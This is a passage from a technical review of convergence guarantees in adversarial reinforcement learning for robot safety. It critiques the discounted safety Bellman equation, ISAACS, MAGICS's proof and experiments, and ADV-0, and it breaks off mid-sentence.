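Repeatedly applying the Isaacs equation can give a wrong answer even for a small table of values. Suppose a robot never moves and has a danger score of −1. The equation becomes $V=\max\{-1,V\}$, and every number from −1 upwards solves it. If the table starts at $V=5$, the robot is wrongly classed as unsafe, and no number of updates will correct this. A grid solver avoids the problem by starting from the danger score, $V=\ell$, but a network with random weights can start at any value.

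Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, added a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Their equation had no adversary. With one, the *discounted safety Bellman equation* is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\max\Bigl\{\ell(s),\;\min_a\max_w V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues after each step. For the parked robot, the only solution is now −1, and with $\gamma=0.9$ each update removes a tenth of the remaining error.

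The general proof starts with two tables whose entries differ by at most $D$ and updates both. Taking the larger of each entry and the same $\ell(s)$ can't widen the gap, and neither can minimising over actions or maximising over disturbances. Multiplying by $\gamma$ then reduces the gap to at most $\gamma D$. An update with this property is a *contraction*. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting table, so the guarantee for tables is global. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the contraction also guarantees convergence for temporal-difference learning, which updates the value from sampled steps.

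The discount also shifts the boundary of the safe set. Suppose the robot's danger score is −1 now, but in $k$ steps it will unavoidably crash and stay at a score of 1. The discounted value is $-1+2\gamma^k$. This is negative when the crash is at least seven steps away with $\gamma=0.9$, or at least 69 steps away with $\gamma=0.99$, so the table wrongly labels the robot safe. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), the solution approaches the undiscounted one as $\gamma$ goes to 1, but the contraction gets weaker. Researchers are still working on this trade-off. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), for example, looks for discounted equations that contract without changing what the value means.

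### How ISAACS trains its networks

ISAACS stands for "Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety". It replaces the table with a critic $Q_\omega(s,a,w)$, and replaces the minimum and maximum with an agent and an adversary. Hsu and colleagues first train the agent without disturbances, and then train an adversary against that fixed agent. After this warm start, training repeats the following steps:

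1. Draw a starting state, and pick an adversary from a leaderboard of past ones, favouring those that win most often. Simulate a run against the current agent and store every step in a *replay buffer*, a large memory of past experience.
2. Draw stored steps and move the critic's estimate $Q_\omega(s,a,w)$ towards the target
$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\max\{\ell(s'),\,Q_{\omega'}(s',a',w')\}.$$
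Here $a'$ and $w'$ come from the current policies, and $\omega'$ is a copy of the critic's weights that changes slowly to steady the training.
3. Update the adversary to raise the critic's estimate.
4. After every $\tau$ updates of the critic and adversary, update the agent once to lower the estimate.
5. From time to time, enter the current agent and adversary in their leaderboards, play every agent against every adversary, and drop the one with the worst record from each list that is over capacity.

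Both policies also get a bonus for acting randomly, and this bonus shrinks during training. Step 4 makes the agent the leader. The critic learns as often as the adversary does, unlike the slow critic in Wang and colleagues' method.

Hsu and colleagues tested the agents on the five-variable car, which drove among five obstacles while the disturbance altered every state variable. They chose this car because they could compare the results with the correct answer from the grid solution. As they allowed larger disturbances, agents trained with random disturbances or none quickly got worse. The agent trained against the strongest adversary came close to the grid solver's policy, although its networks had only about 70,000 parameters.

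Against the grid solver's optimal disturbance, the agent still failed from 10.4 per cent of the truly safe states. The learned adversary also missed some of the agent's weaknesses. Of the states from which the agent fails in the true worst case, 12 per cent looked safe when the learned adversary supplied the disturbance. In a separate test, the critic decided when to override another controller, and the car stayed safe in 94 per cent of runs. A run-time check that covers every permitted disturbance raised this to 100 per cent.

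The 10.4 per cent could come from small networks, unfinished training or a poor equilibrium. A convergence theorem would help separate these explanations, but ISAACS doesn't have one. For a robot with 36 state variables, nobody could measure an equivalent figure, because there is no grid solution to compare with.

### A critic that learns from its own estimates

The contraction proof assumes that each update sets every state's value exactly to its target. A network can't do this, because the same weights determine the values of different states. The critic also computes its targets from its own estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*, so an error in one state's value can spread to other states.

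A version of a standard counterexample shows how this can go wrong. Two states are both at the edge of failure, with $\ell=0$, and the robot moves from the first to the second and stays there. The true value of both is 0. The critic has a single weight $\omega$ and estimates $\omega$ for the first state and $2\omega$ for the second, so $\omega=0$ is exactly right. If training starts at $\omega=1$ with $\gamma=0.95$, both targets are $0.95\times2=1.9$, and the least-squares fit to equal amounts of data from the two states is $\omega=1.14$. Each refit makes the error 14 per cent larger, while a table would converge to zero.

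The divergence is partly due to the mixture of data. A robot that follows its policy spends nearly all its time in the second state, and each fit to that state alone would shrink $\omega$ by 5 per cent. But a replay buffer can contain a very different mixture from the one the current policies produce. The slowly changing copy of the critic would only delay the divergence in this example. ISAACS evidently trained a usable critic on the car, so divergence isn't inevitable, but the contraction argument no longer rules it out.

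### Three learners instead of two

The theorems about τ-GDA cover two players and one fixed cost function. In ISAACS, the critic supplies the cost function and keeps changing it. A proof therefore needs a Jacobian that includes the critic, and it isn't enough for each pair of learners to be stable. Consider

$$f=\tfrac12x^2+xy-\tfrac12y^2+2x\omega,$$

where the agent chooses the lean $x$, the adversary chooses the push $y$, and the critic adjusts $\omega$ to reduce its squared error $\tfrac12(\omega+2y)^2$. If we hold any one of the three at zero, the other two converge to zero with small enough steps.

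The robot, adversary and critic diverge when they learn together. When the robot leans right, the adversary learns to push right. The critic then lowers $\omega$, which makes leaning further right look better, and the robot leans further. Changing the learning rates can't prevent this, because the determinant of the three-by-three Jacobian is −2 and different learning rates only multiply it by positive numbers. Since the determinant is the product of the three eigenvalues, at least one of them always has a negative real part. Wang and colleagues try to prove convergence for all three learners with their method, MAGICS.

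### Costs with kinks

The local theorems rely on second derivatives, so they need a smooth cost, but the maximum in the Isaacs equation has a kink wherever its two arguments are equal. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) identifies this kink and the lack of a contraction as defects of the original equation.

The safest path can lie at a kink in the danger score, where the slope changes abruptly. For example, a car passing through a one-metre gap is safest in the middle, where both sides are equally dangerous. If $x$ is its signed distance from the middle and we ignore its width, the danger score is $|x|-\tfrac12$. The slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other, however close the car is to the middle. Gradient descent with a step of 0.1 might therefore alternate between $0.03$ and $-0.07$ forever. Eigenvalue analysis doesn't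 apply here because the score has no second derivative at its minimum.

The kinks may matter less in practice. Policy updates use the gradient of the critic network, which can be smooth even if the true value isn't, and averaging over many states can smooth out kinks in the critic's loss. However, someone would have to prove that this happens in a given system. Wang and colleagues assume that all the functions in their analysis are smooth.

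### Training against old opponents

Wang and colleagues criticise the 2017 method of adversarial training for ignoring the coupling between the players' objectives. In ISAACS, the coupling is also out of date, because the agent's update uses disturbances from the replay buffer, many of them chosen by earlier versions of the adversary. The adversary's update likewise uses old actions of the agent. The τ-GDA proof assumes that both players follow the gradients of one cost function at their current parameters, which these updates do not do.

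Training against old versions of an opponent can make a stable game unstable. For example, on $f=\tfrac12x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$ with a step of 0.01, both players converge if each responds to the other's current parameter, but they spiral outwards if each responds to the parameter from 30 or more updates ago. A real buffer mixes parameters of many ages, so the threshold would differ, but delay would have the same kind of effect.

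Hsu and colleagues use the leaderboard to bring back old adversaries so that the agent doesn't overfit to a single opponent. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes convergence harder to prove, because dropping an adversary from the leaderboard abruptly changes the data that all three networks learn from. The next update then depends on the training history as well as the current weights, so a Jacobian in those weights alone can't describe it.

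### Conditions nobody can check during training

Even without these obstacles, a local theorem would apply only if training started in the basin of attraction of an equilibrium that nobody has located. The warm start in ISAACS probably brings the networks closer to a good solution, but there is no way to confirm that they are close enough.

The theorem would also require the adversary to be at a strict local best response when training ends. Failing to find a better attack is weak evidence of this if the search uses the same kind of learner. In the car example, Hsu and colleagues could tell what the learned adversary had missed only because they had the grid solution.

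### Solvers that avoid the game

Other neural methods avoid training two players against each other. DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trains one network to satisfy a continuous-time form of the Isaacs equation at sampled states and times. For many robots, a formula gives the best action and the worst disturbance directly from the slope of the value function, so there are no separate policies that could cycle during training. Training is then an ordinary minimisation, which is much easier to analyse. It can still stop at a poor local minimum, and a small average error in the equation doesn't guarantee a small error in the value at any particular state. Hsu and colleagues class DeepReach with the reinforcement learning methods that offer no intrinsic safety guarantee.

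A *control barrier function* defines a smaller safe set in which the robot always has an action that keeps it inside. Engineers often have to design these functions by hand for each system. Hsu and colleagues add that the resulting guarantees have limited robustness to disturbances and may fail when the robot's motors reach their limits. Wang and colleagues describe a method that instead learns the function from expert demonstrations, using the barrier conditions as a training signal. This method also needs no adversary, but the function is a valid certificate only if the conditions hold throughout the region it covers, and training tests them at a finite number of points. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning to construct barrier functions, so training again involves coupled players.

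### ADV-0: a proof for an idealised game

A recent driving method, ADV-0, does come with a convergence theorem. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the adversary is a network that generates the paths of other road users. It tries to raise the driver's cost while staying close to a frozen model of normal traffic, $G_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty for departing from normal traffic is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a temperature $\beta$. For a fixed driver, the best adversary then has a closed form:

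$$G^*(Y)\;\propto\;G_{\text{ref}}(Y)\,\exp\bigl(f(\theta,Y)/\beta\bigr),$$

where $Y$ is a traffic path and $f(\theta,Y)$ is the driver's cost when it meets that path. Paths become more likely the more they hurt the driver, but a path that never occurs in normal traffic keeps probability zero.

Substituting the closed form into the Bellman equation removes the adversary as a separate learner. The equation becomes

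$$V(s)=\min_a\;\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{Y\sim G_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]}{\beta}\right),$$

where $s'$ now depends on $Y$. The logarithm of an average exponential is a softened maximum, and like an ordinary maximum it can't widen the gap between two value functions. The update is therefore a contraction, and exact updates converge from any start.

The trained system solves a different problem:

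| In the theorem | In the trained system |
|---|---|
| The driver's objective includes the KL term | The driver minimises only its driving cost |
| The adversary weighs all possible paths | It selects from a finite set of candidates that its network generates |
| The cost of each path is exact | A quick geometric estimate replaces it |
| Both players optimise exactly | Neural networks take a limited number of training steps |
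| The adversary can choose again at every step | It commits to one path for the whole scenario |

The paper acknowledges the first three differences and limits its theorem to exact optimisation, but its discussion of assumptions doesn't mention the last. The third is the easiest to test. The estimate avoids a full simulation for every candidate attack by comparing the candidate with the driver's recent paths, which can't react to the new attack. In a test with 12,800 full simulations, it ranked 80 per cent of pairs correctly. The attacks it chose reduced the driver's return to 29.9, compared with 27.6 for those chosen by full simulation, so the driver trains against a somewhat weaker adversary than the method is meant to provide.

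The theorem also states that the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, which is doubtful even in the idealised game. In the equation above, the adversary responds to each action. Suppose the driver and the adversary each choose left or right, and the driver's cost is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. If normal traffic is equally likely to go either way and $\beta=0.1$, the equation gives a value of about 0.93, because the adversary can nearly always match the driver's choice. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose at random and the value is 0. The contraction proof still holds, but the fixed point is the solution to a game in which the driver commits first.

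In experiments with six learning algorithms and five test environments, drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed in an average of 24 per cent of scenarios, compared with 28 per cent for CAT, an earlier adversarial method, and 32 per cent for training on recorded traffic. In a longer test of two million steps, none of the five ADV-0 runs diverged, but neither did any of the five CAT runs, so the stability can't be credited to the theorem.

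## What do the proof and experiments for the MAGICS safety method show?

Like ISAACS, MAGICS (Minimax Actors Guided by Implicit Critic Stackelberg) trains three kinds of network: an agent, an adversary and a critic. Its convergence theorem covers all three. Wang and colleagues presented it at a robotics workshop in October 2024, and the proceedings came out in 2026. They say it is, to their knowledge, the first provably convergent neural safety method with more than one player. The theorem is probably true, but parts of its proof need replacing, and the programs in the experiments differ from the algorithm that the theorem describes.

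### A critic that anticipates both policies

Training is a game with three players. The critic leads, the agent follows, and the adversary moves last. Let $f(\omega,\theta,\psi)$ be the agent's cost according to a critic with weights $\omega$, and let $L(\omega,\theta,\psi)$ be the critic's squared error. The critic solves

$$\min_{\omega}\;L(\omega,\theta^*,\psi^*),\qquad\text{where }(\theta^*,\psi^*)\text{ solves }\min_{\theta}\max_{\psi}f(\omega,\theta,\psi).$$

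The two policies train by τ-GDA on the critic's current estimate. The critic follows a Stackelberg gradient, a type of update that *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) developed for games that need not be zero-sum. In MAGICS the critic has two followers whose responses depend on each other, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' critic-led algorithms it had only one.

The derivation is the same as for one follower, except that both policies' gradients are zero at their responses $\theta^*(\omega)$ and $\psi^*(\omega)$. Differentiating in $\omega$ gives

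$$H\begin{pmatrix}\theta^{*\prime}(\omega)\\ \psi^{*\prime}(\omega)\end{pmatrix}=-h_1,\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}A&C\\C^{\top}&B\end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the usual second derivatives of $f$, and $h_1$ contains the derivatives of the policies' gradients in $\omega$. The chain rule then gives the critic's total derivative:

$$D_\omega L=\nabla_\omega L-h_1^{\top}H^{-1}h_2,$$

where $h_2$ stacks the gradients of $L$ in $\theta$ and $\psi$. The order of play between agent and adversary drops out of this formula, because Nash and minimax points satisfy the same first-order equations. The inverse exists at any strict local minimax point, since $\det H=\det B\,\det S$.

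MAGICS can make the three learners from the previous section converge, although they otherwise diverge at any learning rates. Their game had $f=\tfrac12x^2+xy-\tfrac12y^2+2x\omega$, and the critic reduced $\tfrac12(\omega+2y)^2$. For a fixed $\omega$, the lean $x$ and the push $y$ both settle at $-\omega$. Suppose $\omega=-0.1$ and $x=y=0.1$. An ordinary critic moves $\omega$ towards $-0.2$, which would remove its error if the push stayed at 0.1. But the policies then move towards 0.2, and the error grows. The Stackelberg gradient is $-(\omega+2y)$, the negative of the ordinary one, so it moves $\omega$ towards zero. This increases the critic's error at first but brings the policies back towards zero.

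Convergence in this game also requires the other part of the design, a slow critic. If the agent and adversary learn at the same rate and all steps are small, the three learners converge when the critic's rate is below about 0.59 times theirs and diverge when all three rates are equal.

### What Theorem 2 assumes

In Wang and colleagues' model of training, each round updates every network once:

$$\begin{aligned}\omega_{k+1}&=\omega_k-\alpha_k\,(D_\omega L+\text{noise}),\\ \theta_{k+1}&=\theta_k-\eta_k\,(\nabla_\theta f+\text{noise}),\\ \psi_{k+1}&=\psi_k+\tau\eta_k\,(\nabla_\psi f+\text{noise}).\end{aligned}$$

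Suppose that $(\omega^*,\theta^*,\psi^*)$ is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium of the three-player game. Theorem 2 then needs the following:

- The functions are smooth, the three gradients change at a bounded rate as the weights change, and $D_\omega L$ is finite.
- The step sizes $\alpha_k$ and $\eta_k$ each have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.
- The critic becomes negligibly slow, so $\alpha_k/\eta_k\to0$.
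- The noise in every gradient averages to zero, given everything that has happened so far.

The conclusion is that training converges to the equilibrium with probability one if it starts in a certain neighbourhood $U$ of the equilibrium and $\tau$ exceeds a certain finite ratio $\tau^*$. Theorem 3 follows directly from Theorem 2 and extends this result to MAGICS-Safety, which trains the critic with the discounted safety equation.

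The theorem also assumes that the equilibrium exists. Fiez and Ratliff's two-player analysis does not address existence either. A strict equilibrium is impossible if the critic or either policy has the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, so the theorem essentially requires all three networks to be free of it.

The third condition restores a requirement that Fiez and Ratliff had removed for two players. The agent's and adversary's learning rates can keep a fixed ratio, but the critic's must keep shrinking relative to both. The schedules $\eta_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_k=1/k$ meet this condition. After a million rounds, they make the critic's learning rate about 0.4 per cent of the agent's.

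The theorem gives no convergence rate, and progress can be extremely slow with such step-size schedules. If the critic's loss has a curvature of 0.01 in some direction, steps of $1/k$ shrink an error in that direction like $k^{-0.01}$, so a million rounds remove about 13 per cent of the error.

The proof also gives no estimate of the size of the neighbourhood $U$. Fiez and Ratliff give a formula for the size of such a neighbourhood in the two-player case, but it depends on quantities at the equilibrium, and they warn that the neighbourhood could be arbitrarily small. They suggest that a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that always falls during training, could give a better estimate, but such functions are hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

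### How the proof goes, and where it needs repair

The proof first freezes the critic at weights near $\omega^*$. This leaves an ordinary two-player game between the policies, for which Fiez and Ratliff's theorem gives a finite threshold. According to Lemma 1, this threshold changes only a little as the critic varies over a small region, so one ratio is large enough for every critic in the region. The critic's relative speed tends to zero, so the proof treats the critic as stationary and applies Lemma 1 to the policies. A lemma from earlier work on Stackelberg learning is then supposed to complete the argument for all three networks.

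According to Lemma 1, the policies converge to the same point $(\theta^*,\psi^*)$ for every critic in the region. This is false in general because the policies' equilibrium changes with the critic. In the three-learner game, freezing the critic at $\omega=0.1$ makes the lean and push converge to $-0.1$ instead of their equilibrium value of zero.

The next step has a more serious gap. If the critic is frozen, it can't converge to $\omega^*$ unless it started there, so the frozen system can't be exponentially stable in all three sets of weights, although the proof claims it is. Replacing the critic's Stackelberg gradient with an ordinary one leaves the frozen system exactly the same, so the argument up to the final citation would apply unchanged. But the three-learner game diverges when the critic uses an ordinary gradient, however slowly it learns. Convergence must therefore depend on the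 critic's gradient in a way that this part of the proof leaves out.

The proof also uses a stronger condition on the agent than it needs. It assumes that $A\succ0$ and $B\prec0$ at the equilibrium, as at a strict local Nash equilibrium, but $A$ can be negative at a strict local minimax point. If the Nash conditions held, the policies would be stable at every ratio (Fiez and Ratliff's Proposition 3), and the adversary would not need to be fast.

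It isn't clear which kind of equilibrium Wang and colleagues intended. Their formal definition of a differential Stackelberg equilibrium covers two players, but their theorem has three. When they derive the critic's gradient, they call the policies simultaneous, or Nash, followers, which may explain the stronger condition. Because of a sign error, the definition requires the Schur complement to be negative definite. With their Jacobian, it should be positive definite, as it is in Fiez and Ratliff's version.

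A smaller problem concerns the threshold. Lemma 1 bounds its change with Weyl's inequality, a result about the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. The threshold is the largest positive *real* eigenvalue of a certain matrix, if it has one, and Fiez and Ratliff would hardly need that wording if the matrix were always symmetric. Without symmetry the bound can fail badly. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-0.0001&1\end{pmatrix}$$

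has eigenvalues $1\pm0.01i$, neither of them real. Changing the lower-left entry to $+0.0001$ makes them 1.01 and 0.99. A tiny change in one entry has raised the "largest positive real eigenvalue" from none at all to 1.01.

All of this looks repairable. Fix a ratio $\tau$ above the threshold at $\omega^*$. The eigenvalues of the policies' Jacobian vary continuously with the critic's weights, so they keep positive real parts for every critic close enough to $\omega^*$. The policies then follow their moving equilibrium $(\theta^*(\omega),\psi^*(\omega))$, and a slow enough critic in effect descends

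$$\ell(\omega)=L\bigl(\omega,\theta^*(\omega),\psi^*(\omega)\bigr).$$

The critic's Stackelberg gradient is the gradient of this function, which curves upward at $\omega^*$ because the equilibrium is strict. So the critic approaches $\omega^*$, and the policies approach their equilibrium values. Standard theorems on two-timescale learning cover this case, again for runs that stay inside the neighbourhood. The argument does not use $A\succ0$.

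The repaired theorem is slightly weaker than the printed one. Its neighbourhood may depend on $\tau$ and could shrink as $\tau$ grows, and the theorem no longer gives an explicit formula for how much the critic's movement raises the threshold.

Wang and colleagues add that a critical point that isn't an equilibrium becomes unstable at a large enough ratio, so small disturbances should push training away from it. Their supporting lemma again holds the policies' critical point fixed while the critic varies, and it checks only the policies. But a point can fail to be an equilibrium because of the critic alone, when $\ell$ has a maximum there instead of a minimum, and a faster adversary doesn't obviously make such a point unstable.

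### The cost that the critic estimates

If training does reach the equilibrium, the policies are at a local equilibrium for $f$, the critic's estimate, and the theorem doesn't establish how close this estimate is to the true cost. The paper's introduction says that MAGICS converges locally to a *feedback Stackelberg equilibrium*, which it defines by comparing the agent's policy with every permitted policy. But the theorem only supports a comparison with nearby network weights, based on the critic's estimates.

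Making the critic the leader adds a difficulty of its own. A leading critic can reduce its error by learning to predict better, but also by steering the policies towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Take a robot that chooses a position $x$ and then pays a cost that averages $(x-1)^2$, but varies from run to run with variance $0.6x^2$. The best position is 1. Let the critic's estimate be $x^2-2\omega x+1$, which is exactly right at $\omega=1$. The agent responds to any critic by choosing $x=\omega$, and the critic's expected squared error against sampled costs is

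$$4x^2(1-\omega)^2+0.6x^2.$$

A critic that treats $x$ as fixed moves to $\omega=1$, and the robot ends up at the best position. A leading critic instead substitutes $x=\omega$ and minimises $4\omega^2(1-\omega)^2+0.6\omega^2$. This increases with $\omega$ for all $\omega>0$, so the critic moves to $\omega=0$ even when it starts at the correct answer, $\omega=1$. The robot then ends up at $x=0$, where the cost is always 1 and therefore perfectly predictable. This point is a strict equilibrium with the critic as leader, so a local convergence theorem applies to it.

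The example is extreme, since a critic with many weights and plenty of data may gain little from steering. But MAGICS trains its critic against sampled estimates, and the danger seems real for a robot whose safest manoeuvres have variable outcomes. None of the experiments compares MAGICS with a version in which the policies lead the critic, the order that worked better for Zheng and colleagues.

### The algorithm that ran

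The MAGICS algorithm, as printed, trains both policies to convergence before every critic update. The analysis instead covers a version that updates all three networks once per round and relies on the critic's shrinking learning rate to make them learn at different speeds. Training stops when all three gradients are small, which can also happen at a spurious critical point.

Two versions of MAGICS adapt standard algorithms. One uses advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns from fresh runs of the current policies, and the other uses SAC. The critic's Stackelberg gradient makes both more expensive:

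| Version | Cost of a gradient step, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| A2C | about 5.5 |
| SAC, full Hessian | about 10.5 |
| SAC, empirical Fisher matrix | about 1.8 |

Most of the computation goes into building $H$ and solving a linear system with it. Wang and colleagues say they can't use the usual shortcut of multiplying $H$ by vectors without storing it. That seems too pessimistic, at least for SAC, because $H$ is the Hessian of one function with respect to both policies' weights, and iterative solvers exist for symmetric matrices with eigenvalues of both signs.

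They chose instead to replace the Hessian in the SAC version with an *empirical Fisher matrix*, the average over sampled data of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,g_i^{\top}.$$

This takes little computation because it needs only first derivatives. But it measures how much the gradients vary from sample to sample, which in general isn't curvature. Its rank is at most $N$, so it has no inverse when the network has more weights than the batch has samples, unless one adds something to it.

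A bigger worry is that $F$ never has a negative eigenvalue, while at a strict local minimax point $H$ has one for every weight in the adversary's network, because the adversary is at a maximum. In the three-learner game, the true matrix has 1 and $-1$ on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Replacing it with a positive definite matrix that has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere changes the critic's gradient from $-(\omega+2y)$ to $\tfrac73(\omega+2y)$. The correction then points the wrong way, and the critic moves in the harmful direction more than twice as fast as an ordinary critic would. The implementation may flip the sign of one player's block, but Wang and colleagues mention only a sum of rank-one matrices. Either way, Theorem 2 doesn't cover the Fisher version, because that version doesn't follow $D_\omega L$.

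The A2C version keeps second derivatives, but the sign of one formula in the paper appears to be reversed. Theorem 1 gives an estimator for the gradient of the critic's error with respect to the policy's weights. When the critic's estimate is above the true value, raising the true value reduces the error, but the printed formula has it increasing the error. This may be a misprint that never reached the code. If the code used the formula as printed, the critic's correction had the wrong sign there too.

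Even with exact formulas, the noise condition would be hard to meet. Wang and colleagues note that samples give unbiased estimates of each term in the SAC correction, but inverting a noisy Hessian introduces bias, as it does in Huang and colleagues' method. For example, if a curvature of 2 is estimated as 1 or 3 with equal probability, the estimates average 2, but their inverses average 0.67 instead of the correct 0.5.

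The safety version has a misprint that is easier to settle. Its discounted equation, as printed, takes the smaller of two terms where it should add them, so the safety margin would vanish from the equation as $\gamma$ approached 1. The critic's loss uses the correct sum but omits the equation's target set, so as written it trains a robot only to stay safe, not also to reach a goal.

### The pendulum and half-cheetah tournaments

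The simulated tests compare MAGICS with two simpler methods. One keeps τ-GDA for the policies but updates the critic with an ordinary gradient. The other, the baseline, also uses an ordinary gradient for the critic but trains every network at the same learning rate. Agents trained with each method then played against adversaries trained with all three.

In the pendulum task, two torques act against each other on a rod. The agent wins if it swings the rod up with more than five seconds left and then keeps the tip within 10 degrees of vertical. The table shows the percentage of games each agent won.

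| Agent | Against MAGICS's adversary | Against the τ-GDA-only adversary | Against the baseline's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS (A2C) | 78.8 | 67.4 | 74.6 |
| τ-GDA only (A2C) | 36.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 |
| Baseline (A2C) | 59.6 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| MAGICS (SAC) | 66.5 | 63.25 | 80.75 |
| τ-GDA only (SAC) | 51.5 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Baseline (SAC) | 61.25 | 60.25 | 80.25 |

With A2C, the MAGICS agent beat the baseline agent against every adversary, by 9 to 22 points. Surprisingly, making the adversary faster without changing the critic (middle row) did worse than using equal rates throughout, by 15 to 23 points. The ratio may have been badly tuned, since a large one can make the agent learn slowly. A sweep over several ratios would have tested this. These results don't support using τ-GDA on its own, and any improvement should be attributed to the critic's Stackelberg gradient.

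In the first row, the MAGICS agent won 78.8 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained with, but only 67.4 per cent against the one from τ-GDA alone. Its own adversary was therefore not a best response, since the τ-GDA adversary did better against the same agent. The theorem allows this because it concerns only small changes to the adversary's weights. But it means that the agent's win rate against the adversary it trained with is at least 11 percentage points higher than its worst-case win rate.

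The A2C results don't support Wang and colleagues' argument that MAGICS's adversary was a strong one that "can resoundingly defeat" the other agents. The agent trained with τ-GDA alone lost most of its games against every adversary, not just MAGICS's, and the baseline agent beat MAGICS's adversary more often than it beat its own. On average, the three agents won 58 per cent of games against MAGICS's adversary and 55 per cent against each of the other two.

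Each A2C figure comes from five sets of 100 games, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so luck in the games can't easily explain an 11-point gap. But luck in training could explain much of the gap if each method had only one trained pair. The description of the A2C results mentions random starting states but not separately trained policies.

The SAC results are less favourable to MAGICS. Its agent leads the baseline by 5.25, 3 and 0.5 percentage points. The figures are multiples of 0.25 per cent, which fits 400 games but not 500, and with 400 games the largest lead is only about one and a half standard errors. The clearest difference is between the adversaries. Agents won about 60 per cent of games against the two τ-GDA adversaries and 81 per cent against the baseline's, so a faster learning rate seems to have produced a stronger opponent here.

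In the other task, a half-cheetah runs to the right while the adversary applies extra torques to its paws. The table shows the agent's return.

| Agent | Against MAGICS's adversary | Against the τ-GDA-only adversary | Against the baseline's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS (A2C) | 972 ± 289 | 968 ± 377 | 1122 ± 137 |
| τ-GDA only (A2C) | 316 ± 282 | 285 ± 275 | 326 ± 277 |
| Baseline (A2C) | 361 ± 155 | 336 ± 116 | 409 ± 118 |
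| MAGICS (SAC) | 1444 ± 143 | 1459 ± 145 | 1557 ± 114 |
| τ-GDA only (SAC) | 1218 ± 52 | 1207 ± 75 | 1229 ± 52 |
| Baseline (SAC) | 990 ± 343 | 1017 ± 326 | 1021 ± 322 |

This is the best evidence for the method. The A2C agent earned 2.7 to 2.9 times the baseline's return, and if the spreads are standard deviations over five training runs, the difference is much larger than the variation between runs. The baseline's adversary learned to flip the robot over, and the baseline agent never learned to get up again and wriggled along on its face and back instead. The MAGICS agent turned the fall into a roll and landed on its feet.

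τ-GDA alone again did worse than the baseline with A2C, but with SAC it did better, by about 200 points. The same change helped in one algorithm and hurt in the other, so these experiments don't settle whether it is a good idea. And the SAC version of MAGICS, which did best of all, is the one that uses the Fisher matrix. Its success is a reason to try the method but can't count as confirmation of the theorem.

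The tournament isn't a severe test of robustness either. Swapping one adversary for another changed the SAC agents' returns by at most 8 per cent. Wang and colleagues also plot the best MAGICS agent's results against the baseline's strongest and weakest adversaries. They report that its return fell only slightly, while the baseline agents did extremely badly against MAGICS adversaries. In the table, though, the A2C baseline's return drops only from 409 against its own adversary to 361 against MAGICS's, so most of its deficit relative to the MAGICS agent was present before the swap. All of these adversaries came from the original training runs. Wang and colleagues didn't freeze an agent and train a new adversary to defeat it, as Pinto and colleagues had done in 2017.

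### A person tugging at a four-legged robot

Wang and colleagues ran the hardware test on a Unitree Go-2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, 36 state variables and no camera input to its controller. They compared MAGICS-Safety with Hsu and colleagues' ISAACS. Both used the network architecture from *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for overriding a robot's unsafe actions. Both trained in a simulator for 1.5 million steps, with an adversary that could pull on the robot with up to 50 newtons of force.

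On the real robot, each trained system worked as a *safety filter*, in which the critic monitors the robot's state and the safety policy takes over when the estimated margin gets too small. A person tugged the robot from different angles with varying force. With MAGICS-Safety, the robot stayed up for the whole 25 seconds, although the force peaked above 120 newtons, more than twice the limit in training. With ISAACS, it fell under tugs that peaked below 120 newtons.

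A policy trained entirely in simulation withstood these tugs on a real robot, which is encouraging, but the test is a weak comparison of the two methods. The paper shows the force over time for one trial of each and gives no success rate over repeated trials. The person also couldn't apply the same tugs twice, and their direction and timing matter as much as their strength. A pull is much harder to resist when two of the robot's feet are off the ground than when the robot is planted.

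Peak force is also a poor measure of difficulty. A pull of 120 newtons that lasts a tenth of a second delivers an impulse of 12 newton-seconds, while a steady pull of 50 newtons for one second delivers 50. A robot could therefore survive the higher peak and still fall during a longer, weaker pull within its training limit. A much better comparison would use a mechanical puller to apply the same set of forces to both systems, with several training seeds for each.

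The filter also makes a failure harder to interpret. The robot may fall because the safety policy is weak or because the critic switches control to it too late, and comparing complete systems can't distinguish between these causes. The theorem couldn't do so either, even if training had met all its conditions, because it concerns an equilibrium against simulated tugs of at most 50 newtons and the test exceeded that limit.

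## What can training do when it starts far from an equilibrium?

The convergence theorems for τ-GDA and MAGICS don't cover training that starts far from an equilibrium, as it may with random weights. Such training may settle at a much worse equilibrium or never settle at all, and there are strong reasons to think no general-purpose algorithm can prevent this. More is possible if the agent only has to withstand one specified method of attack.

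### Two equilibria and a trap

The four-parameter game in which Fiez and Ratliff constructed a spurious attractor also has two Nash equilibria of very different quality. The agent controls $x_1,x_2$, the adversary controls $y_1,y_2$, and the cost is

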